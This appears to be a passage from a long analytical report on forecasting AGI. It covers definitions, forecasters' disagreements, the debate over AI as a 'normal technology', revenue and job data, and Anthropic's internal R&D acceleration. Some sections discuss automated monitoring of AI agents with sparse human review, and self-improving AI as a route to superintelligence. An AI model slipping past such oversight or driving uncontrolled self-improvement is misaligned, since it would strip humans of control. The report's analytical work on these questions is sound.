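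The panel's agreement is also a different event from the arrival of AGI. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks most colleagues will take another decade to accept it, should answer 2050. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported forecasts on an earlier question of this kind, some readers objected that it presented predictions about what panellists would say as predictions about what would happen. The institute reworded the report in response.

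Even a definition this exact can change when it is restated. In a footnote to the 2026 results, the institute describes the AGI milestone as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human in a profession is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, so the panel's 2050 date does not apply to the footnote's definition.

Alongside its AGI forecast, the same panel forecast how well AI would do on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert saw a 50 per cent chance that AI would succeed on 80 per cent of them by 2030, 20 years before the panel's date for AGI.

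Surprisingly, the panel seems to consider AI more likely to be transformative by about 2040 than to meet the institute's definition of AGI by then. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20 per cent chance of it by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The comparison is rough, since the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians.

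### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, has two long-running questions about general AI. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on sentences whose meaning depends on common sense | Average at least 90% on exam questions from many fields |
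| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US school exam | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games or physical skill | Explore every room of an old Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

The question stays open until a system passes all four tests, so the forecast date depends on whichever test AI passes last. For general AI, this could easily be the model car, and then the date that newspapers report as the crowd's AGI forecast is mostly a forecast about robotics. For weakly general AI, the date may depend partly on whether anyone bothers to test a leading model on the Atari game under the right conditions.

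The full criteria for general AI, which the prediction site Manifold copied for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also exclude a collection of specialized programs. A system has to be integrated enough to explain its answers or describe its progress while building the car. The question is settled if someone demonstrates a system that passes every test, if a system's developers credibly state that it would pass, or if a committee decides by majority vote. Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" would not be enough, because he did not say that Astra could pass these tests.

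Matthew Barnett, who wrote the general AI question in 2020, would sit on the committee and choose its other two members. The criteria have changed slightly since 2020. Manifold's copy requires the 90 per cent average and at least 75 per cent in every exam subject, while a copy from March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average.

The forecast dates have moved much more than the criteria. The table shows the median forecasts at several points in time for two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

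| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020.

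Part of the more recent movement happens automatically as time passes. In February 2025, forecasters saw a substantial chance that a weakly general system would appear that year. When the year ended without one, that probability had to move to later dates, even if nobody had become more pessimistic about AI. This can't easily explain why the date for general AI moved three and a half years later between February and October 2025, then about three years earlier over the following year. The definition hardly changed, so most of this movement must reflect changing views about AI or a change in who was forecasting.

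In the latest forecasts for the two Metaculus questions, defining AGI by stricter tests adds about three years. Forecasters are very uncertain under either definition. The middle half of their forecast for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a much wider range than the gap between the two questions.

Metaculus forecasters expect general AI around 2030, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI around 2050. This gap is harder to explain. Metaculus requires a robotic skill, and the institute does not. But Metaculus requires only one successful demonstration of that skill, while the institute requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every office occupation at a limited cost. The institute's standard is probably much harder to meet. Different people also answered the two questions, so the definitions may account for only part of the 20-year gap.

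### From an ability to its effects

Changing the milestone can change a forecaster's date even when their view of the technology stays the same. In a recorded conversation in 2025 with Ege Erdil, then his colleague at the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett said he expected AI capable of producing economic growth of 30 per cent a year to arrive in roughly ten to 15 years, or possibly sooner. His median date for the growth itself was about 20 years away, or slightly more.

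The difference came from doubt about what the technology would do to the economy. Even with cheap AI as good as humans at everything, Barnett was only "70, 80%" sure that growth would become so fast. The effect on the forecast follows arithmetically from that probability. A later section covers the economic reasons for the doubt.

Let C(t) be the probability that the capability exists by year t, and G(t) the probability that 30 per cent growth has begun by then. Suppose that such growth can't happen without the capability, and that the capability has a 0.75 chance of leading to it whenever it arrives. Then:

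G(t) ≤ 0.75 × C(t)

The two sides are equal if the growth begins as soon as the capability exists, and any delay makes G(t) smaller. For G(t) to reach 0.5, C(t) must reach at least 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. The median date for the growth is therefore no earlier than the year the capability becomes 67 per cent likely, whereas the median date for the capability is the year it becomes 50 per cent likely.

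How many years this adds depends on how quickly C(t) rises. As an illustration, take a median of 12.5 years for the capability, the middle of Barnett's range, and assume that it is equally likely to arrive in any year if it has not arrived already. This gives:

C(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/12.5)

C(t) reaches 50 per cent after 12.5 years and 67 per cent after about 20. Changing the milestone from the capability to the growth therefore adds more than seven years to the median, and the result is close to Barnett's own estimate. If the capability had an 80 per cent chance of leading to the growth, the median would be about 18 years away, and with a 70 per cent chance it would be about 23.

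A forecast has no median date if the event has less than a 50 per cent chance of ever happening. A forecaster could be certain that the capability will exist next year and still think that 30 per cent growth will probably never happen. Someone who heard only the growth forecast might mistake that forecaster for a sceptic about AI, when the doubt is about economics.

### Different answers to the same question

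Definitions do not explain the main disagreement between Barnett and Erdil. The two also discussed when economic growth would exceed 5 per cent a year for a couple of years in a row. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years away and Erdil's was about 35, so their forecasts differed by a factor of about three even though they used the same definition.

The forecasts depended less on the milestone than on who was forecasting. Erdil expected that in about 30 years AI would be able to do any job that could in principle be done remotely, only five years before he expected the faster growth. Barnett expected 30 per cent growth roughly five to ten years after the capability. Their forecasts for 5 per cent growth differed by 20 years or more.

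They also agreed that most of AI's economic value would come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and that brilliant AI scientists would matter less than many people suppose. Erdil's forecast was longer because he saw slow progress in the skills that ordinary work requires, such as carrying out a long plan and changing it when circumstances change. In programming competitions, AI had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best. But Anthropic's Claude needed 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, even though its training had probably included many guides to the game. Erdil saw no clear trend in these practical skills that he could extrapolate.

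Barnett agreed that current systems had this weakness, and described an AI agent that kept getting stuck in loops while browsing the web. Their disagreement seems to come partly from their initial forecasts. Before learning much about AI, Erdil might have put 30 per cent growth about 200 years away, while Barnett would have said the late 21st century. Both had since moved to earlier dates.

Evidence can change this kind of disagreement, unlike a dispute about words. In November 2023, Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job to arrive in 40 years. By the time of the conversation, his estimate had fallen to 30. His main reason for becoming less cautious was AI companies' revenue. He had expected the leading companies to need about ten years to earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year, but now thought they would do so by 2028 or 2029.

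Larger groups disagree in similar ways. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an earlier survey in which the median date for "human-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, was 2030. This task requirement is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's 90 per cent, although the definition has no limit on cost. A stricter definition should normally give a later date, but this one is 20 years earlier, so the most likely explanation is that the two groups have different expectations about AI.

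Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in forecasts from the institute's own panel into the uncertainty each expert expressed and the differences between experts. Each accounted for roughly half. Everyone answered the same written questions, so different definitions of AGI can't explain the differences between experts, though some panellists may have understood a question differently from others, as respondents to the AI Impacts survey perhaps did.

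In the AI Impacts survey, replacing tasks with occupations changed the 50 per cent date by more than Barnett and Erdil differed. This doesn't show that definitions matter more than beliefs, because the survey's two definitions describe almost the same event. If their meanings are so close, most of the gap must come from how people thought about the questions. The result is better evidence that researchers' long-range forecasts are unstable than that the choice between those two milestones is important. Definitions differ more when one describes an ability and the other describes the economic growth it might cause, but in Barnett's case that difference had a smaller effect.

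Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to suspect that the institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 are too late, especially since its experts and superforecasters gave such similar answers.

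But accuracy over a year or two does not necessarily show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI contrasts Erdil with Eli Lifland, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. The two disagree about what higher test scores will lead to, so they could predict the same scores for years and still disagree about when AI will transform the economy. Revenue is a more direct test of that disagreement. According to the AI Futures Project, forecasters underestimated revenue growth in 2025 even though their predictions of test scores were about right.

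## Does a single threshold hide the gradual path of AI?

Forecasting a year for AGI implies that the world will change in that year or soon after. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the term's main fault. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), they argue that no level of AI ability will have sudden effects, and that a company's announcement of AGI should not change anyone's plans.

People who debate this argument often run together three claims:

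- AI abilities grow smoothly.
- The effects of AI arrive smoothly.
- No threshold in AI development matters much.

Any of these can be true without the others. AI's abilities could grow smoothly and still have sudden effects if thousands of employers were waiting for the same level of reliability. Its effects could also spread slowly through most of the economy while one threshold, such as AI that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, mattered a great deal.

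### The case against a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose arrival was obvious and had immediate effects. They saw the release of OpenAI's o3 as evidence that AGI would not be so easy to recognise, because some commentators called o3 AGI while others saw a marginal improvement.

They then imagine a future system designed like o3 but much more competent. It can find any web page it needs and run any program it downloads, so it plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. It arguably meets some definitions of AGI. But it can't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrain it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to fail badly at many real jobs.

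They next consider diffusion, the spread of a technology through products, firms, habits and law after its invention. AI changes the economy only when people use it. Widespread use requires companies to turn models into useful products, workers to learn to use them, firms to reorganise, and lawmakers to settle what is allowed. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adoption begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and people adapt more fully when they come to expect software made for them personally.

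Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades, as it did for earlier technologies, but they still expect it to be important. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the longer paper behind the essay, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. They also point out that annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent, and was extraordinary because it continued for decades.

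Electricity shows why the delay can be so long. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but electric motors provided only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and did not provide half until about 1920. Steam-powered factories drove their machines from long rotating shafts. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and move into cheaper single-storey buildings. That took new factories and engineers who knew how to design them, and manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s.

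It would have been true to announce in 1882 that electricity had arrived, but factory owners could not have used that announcement to decide when to rebuild. AI may spread faster because most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs. But a firm that gives every employee a chatbot and changes nothing else is much like a factory owner who switched to electricity and kept the old shafts.

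Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to rivalry between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to 12 months behind American ones, and argued that a lead of months matters little if each country needs decades to put the technology to use. This is one of their reasons for opposing a Manhattan Project for AGI. The argument is weaker for uses that do not depend on the wider economy, the most important of which may be using AI to improve AI.

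Narayanan and Kapoor answer fears of catastrophe by separating capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people give it, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. A system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They think Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mixes the two when he describes "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems and also to order materials and direct experiments. A system that can prove theorems can order materials only if someone gives it an account and a budget. Because people decide how much power to grant, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that humanity must lose control once AI reaches some level of capability.

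The distinction is sound, but competition may leave people less choice than the distinction implies. If rival firms do better by letting AI make their decisions, a company whose chief executive refuses may go out of business. Narayanan accepts that companies are heading towards this kind of dependence, though he expects it to take decades. He compares it to companies' dependence on the internet, without which none could compete today.

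Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that a declaration of AGI gives businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. The declarations of September 2026 support them so far, since investors ignored Huang's. But their conclusion is only about declarations, and a firm that sensibly ignores the word "AGI" can still act on evidence that a particular system now does its accounts reliably. A government can likewise act on evidence of a particular danger.

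### The last job and the first disaster

Cotra and Narayanan had already discussed the main objection to this view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in Asterisk magazine in April 2025. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, worked on how the world could anticipate and prepare for very advanced AI.

Narayanan argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. To do many jobs well, AI will have to learn inside real organisations, where errors have serious consequences and people are reluctant to be test subjects. He thought this explained why tools that write research reports were already useful while shopping agents were not, since a reader can skip a poor paragraph but a wrong purchase costs money.

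Cotra replied that the two of them were asking different questions. The date when AI takes over every job depends on the most cautious adopters, in fields such as medicine and law. A hospital, for example, may wait years for approval to use an AI system. Cotra wanted to know when the first explosive consequences might occur. These are most likely to come from harmful uses, such as terrorism, because regulation and customers' preferences do not hold them back.

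Her other concern was that the effects of AI could be "back-loaded". An AI company might put most of its effort into using AI to research better AI and chips, and sell just enough products to keep investors interested. It would have little reason to struggle to build a good personal assistant now if that would be easy after a few years of much faster progress. People outside the company would see modest products for years and then face a far more capable system with little warning.

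Narayanan thought this unlikely. He said that companies had already had to put more work into products than they wanted, and that much of the learning has to come from real use. He predicted that effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies.

But Narayanan might support drastic action at a threshold much more specific than AGI. Cotra asked him to suppose that a controlled trial found AI could already talk high-school students through making smallpox. He would have preferred to control the materials and check buyers' identities, and he hoped that earlier tests would give warning before AI reached that point. Still, he could see a case for some kind of pause in AI development if the evidence was strong enough and freely available models were less capable than the best ones.

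Their disagreement is hard to turn into a forecasting question. Narayanan said the idea of a speed limit is too broad for a site such as Metaculus but is still testable. He suggested choosing indicators for each worldview, gathering data and judging which worldview fits better. Cotra proposed more specific observations, and Narayanan agreed some would shift his views. One was a general personal assistant, available by 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it. Another was evidence from inside AI companies that staff were rapidly handing broad responsibilities to AI, up to those of a team leader or someone who controls significant spending. Narayanan said the second would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

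Narayanan described a gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably. GPT-6 Astra's results fit that description, since they are mixed on ordinary computer work and the model can work alone for a much shorter time when people need higher reliability. Cotra suspected that the gap came from a few missing skills, chiefly noticing one's own mistakes and learning from few examples. If so, AI could become more reliable in many jobs at once when it acquires those skills, and the effects would be less gradual than Narayanan expects.

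### Early effects on the economy

AI companies' revenue has grown quickly since 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. According to Financial Times figures that the software developer Willison (2026) collected, Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, and 6,000 customers were each spending at least $100,000 a year.

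Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's effects. A company may pay for AI that it is only trying out. But Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that customers probably get more value than they pay for, because competition from open-source models keeps prices down.

By the summer of 2026, the two companies were together taking in about $105 billion a year, roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. That share is small enough to fit the view that AI has barely begun to spread, but the growth rate is harder to reconcile with a process that takes decades. If this revenue tripled every year, it would equal 10 per cent of world output in a little over four years. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore requires growth to slow sharply and soon. It may already be slowing: Anthropic's revenue rose by 38 per cent between May and July, a rate that would multiply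 it by seven over a year, compared with more than eighty at the pace of early 2026.

A gradual process can also look like a turning point when companies' figures are combined. Todd finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from adding the revenues of companies that grow at different rates. Suppose one company has $6 billion in revenue and multiplies it by 3.5 each year, while another has $1 billion and multiplies it by ten. Their combined revenue grows 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

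Effects on employment are less certain. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its trend from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts actual white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall mainly to employers who stopped hiring rather than to layoffs.

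The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the gap. Interest rates also rose, and many firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the decline began long before AI advances threatened more widespread job losses. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and AI could do very little office work without constant help, so AI can't easily explain the start of the decline, although it may have prolonged it.

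The size of the gap also depends on the method. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, used a different group of industries in *Three Million Missing Jobs* and found a shortfall of about 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent of the trend. The institute's own November report found 4.5 per cent. Both estimates assume that growth before the pandemic would otherwise have continued.

Job advertisements give more direct evidence about AI because they can be compared across industries. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Higher interest rates might have hurt these industries more than others, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI were taking over routine work that firms used to give to beginners.

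If AI accounts for even part of these losses, its effects began well before most people agreed that AGI existed. They would have built up through thousands of separate decisions not to fill a post, with no single event for a government to react to. This is good evidence for gradual effects, and a government that waited for AGI before studying AI and employment would have missed the beginning of them.

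The employment figures are weak evidence about the other two claims. Employment can change slowly while AI's abilities jump, because firms take time to respond. The figures also can't rule out Cotra's fear, since one disastrous misuse of AI could happen while employment looked normal. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* makes a related criticism. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" to doubt that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and that a slow labour market would not make such a technology normal.

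### Faster change inside the laboratories

Part of what Cotra wanted to know about AI companies is now public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its own research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then graded the result on a scale proposed by Epoch AI,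 from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude did not reach AL5 on any task, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work.

Claude is therefore rating its own contribution for Anthropic, the company that sells it. The work Claude leads may also matter less than the rest, so its share of the progress need not be 26 per cent. If Anthropic used the same method in both months, these problems affect each month's figure more than the trend. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss as the result of generous ratings.

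Such a fast rise could come from steady improvement in Claude's abilities. Suppose the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve, with a few easy tasks, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. If AI gains the same amount of ability every month, it first passes the few easy tasks and then reaches the many medium ones. At a steady pace, a share of 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August implies about 7 per cent in May, 58 per cent in November and 85 per cent the following February. Only the February and August figures come from Anthropic, and real tasks may not follow a bell curve. But the example shows how steady growth in ability can change a workplace within a year, and why the last few tasks may still take much longer.

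The same publication is relevant to the distinction between capability and power. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026. An automatic system checked actions before the agents took them and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. Another system reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 conversation records a week, of which the 50 or so most serious went to human reviewers. People at Anthropic chose how much power to give Claude, as Narayanan and Kapoor said they could. They gave it a great deal, and people review very few of its actions because software does almost all the checking.

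Anthropic's figures measure who does the research, not how fast it advances. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated the company's speed between August and October. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. They tentatively attributed 80 per cent of it to AI.

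Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, measured by an index that combines many test scores. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

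This is the best available evidence against steady growth in abilities, if "steady" means a constant rate. The rate seems to have increased, although METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complicated work. In 2025, Cotra described evidence that Narayanan agreed would change his views, and part of it now exists. Anthropic's staff have quickly handed over a large share of one kind of work to AI, but the figures cover AI research, not purchasing, sales or company management.

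In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them. They argued that if one product can change someone's view of where AI is going, that view had little evidence behind it. By the same reasoning, Astra's launch alone should not move anyone away from Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Six months of change in how a leading company does its research is a better reason to reconsider.

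### Thresholds that are not AGI

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI could speed up AI research without limit. They expected obstacles such as the cost of computing, the need to gather data from the real world, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. But they acknowledged that they could be wrong, that some effects might be sudden, and that the world needs early warning of AI that improves itself. They objected that "AGI" does not provide this warning, because a system could meet a definition of AGI without being able to speed up research much, or could speed up research a lot without meeting the definition.

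Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains how very fast progress could come from ordinary improvements. It considers AI that can do all the work of AI research while the amount of computer hardware stays fixed. Better software lets the same hardware do more research, which leads to better software, but each improvement is harder to find than the one before. A simplified version of the model shows which effect wins. Let S be the quality of AI software, E the total research effort so far, and r the number of times software quality doubles when total effort doubles:

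S = Eʳ

If AI does all the research, the effort added each year is proportional to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to:

S^(1 − 1/r)

When r is 1, software improves at a constant percentage rate. When r is 1.5, the growth rate rises by 26 per cent with each doubling of quality, so every doubling comes sooner than the last. When r is 0.75, the growth rate falls by 21 per cent with each doubling, so progress slows. Forethought interprets the evidence as showing that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, which means that r is above 1. It accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each model would slow this process, but thinks both obstacles can be worked around.

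AI's abilities never jump in this model, but two thresholds still matter, and neither requires AI to match humans at most tasks. One is the point at which AI takes over the research, and the other is the value of r that separates acceleration from slowdown. So evidence of smooth growth can't show that no threshold matters.

Anthropic has adopted a threshold of this kind in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. This threshold is far more exact than any common definition of AGI, and the change it describes could matter before its effects are visible in the wider economy.

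It has still been hard to tell whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic later wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, takes it to show that the threshold for dramatic acceleration has already been crossed.

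Whether the threshold has been met depends partly on how one reads the policy. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the speed to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That falls short if AI must supply the whole doubling. The increase may be enough if the total speed has to double and AI only has to be the main cause. In any case, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is consistent with the threshold being met or missed. A precise threshold can therefore be hard to observe in some of the same ways as AGI, but better data could narrow down the quantity in dispute here.

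People also disagree about what follows from crossing the threshold. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar date for fully self-improving AI and stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck. The extrapolation rests on about a year of faster progress at one company. That is too little evidence to show that the acceleration will compound, but enough to justify preparing for the possibility, and preparing doesn't require deciding whether Claude is AGI.

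Cotra and Narayanan agreed in 2025 that outsiders should be able to see how AI companies use AI internally. METR's investigation came closer to this than anything before it, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. Governments reading the published version therefore can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

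## Do people ask too much of AI before they count a job as automated?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. That quarter would count as automated if AI only had to do most of the work, but none of the research would count if automation meant that no human took part.

The automation bar is the standard an AI system must meet before people let it replace a human or count the work as automated. The bar is often high, for several unrelated reasons. A job contains many tasks, and a person may still be needed for the hardest ones. People want machines to be safer than humans. Humans can also use AI to improve their own work, which raises the standard that AI alone has to match. Some customers insist on a person, and some laws require one, however good the machine is. Many definitions of AGI refer to jobs or to human performance, so where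 the bar is set affects when forecasters expect AGI and what they expect to happen before it.

### The hardest task in the job

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho, a researcher there, describes trying to get AI to do three tasks from his own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, then estimated when AI would do it well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Ho's date for an even chance of success |
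|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with inaccurate predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that Ho would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Transfer a finished article to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

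The last task, copying and pasting text from one web page to another, is tedious and takes Ho about two hours. Claude could not do it reliably. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, so it is difficult to predict which part of a job will be automated last.

The date for automating a whole job is also later than the dates for its parts suggest. Ho gave AI a 10 per cent chance of managing the website by the end of 2026, 5 per cent for the article and 10 per cent for the transfer. If these were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.05 per cent. Progress on one task probably goes with progress on the others, but the chance of all three still can't exceed the 5 per cent for the article.

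These tasks are also only part of Ho's job. If AI took them over, he would spend his time on other work, which would then become the obstacle to automating his job. He gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast, which staff prepare for by writing questions. Once AI writes better questions than they do, the hard part will be understanding a guest's answer during the recording and following up on it. Ho expects to spend several years managing AI systems and doing whatever they can't before his job disappears.

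Driving a taxi looks more like a single task, but it includes rare and awkward situations, such as a closed road or a police officer directing traffic by hand. A driverless car that handles every ordinary street still needs some way to deal with them.

### Safer than a human driver

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

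| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counted its own crashes, regardless of fault, using reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it used police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same cities. It included only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

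The regulator estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. The main result does not depend on the correction, because the figures for airbags and serious injuries are not corrected this way and show at least as large a difference.

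Another limit, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Deaths are also too rare to compare with much confidence. The US has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked each of 499 people whether a stated level of traffic risk was acceptable, either for self-driving cars or for ordinary ones. They compared the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups accepted, and calculated that people would tolerate self-driving cars if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Half of the respondents would find a risk broadly acceptable only if it were about 100 times lower than the existing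 traffic risk.

Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, measured by the rate of injury crashes, or 3.8 times as safe without the correction for unreported crashes. That is near the level of safety that people in the survey would tolerate, but far below the level that half of them wanted. The comparison is rough, since people may want a different margin for deaths than for injuries.

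People seem to raise the bar further after seeing a machine make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this reaction. In the first, about 360 people used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions with smaller errors on average. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's further predictions or on their own. They forgave their own errors more easily than the model's. Those who had seen how the model performed chose it much less often than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than they did.

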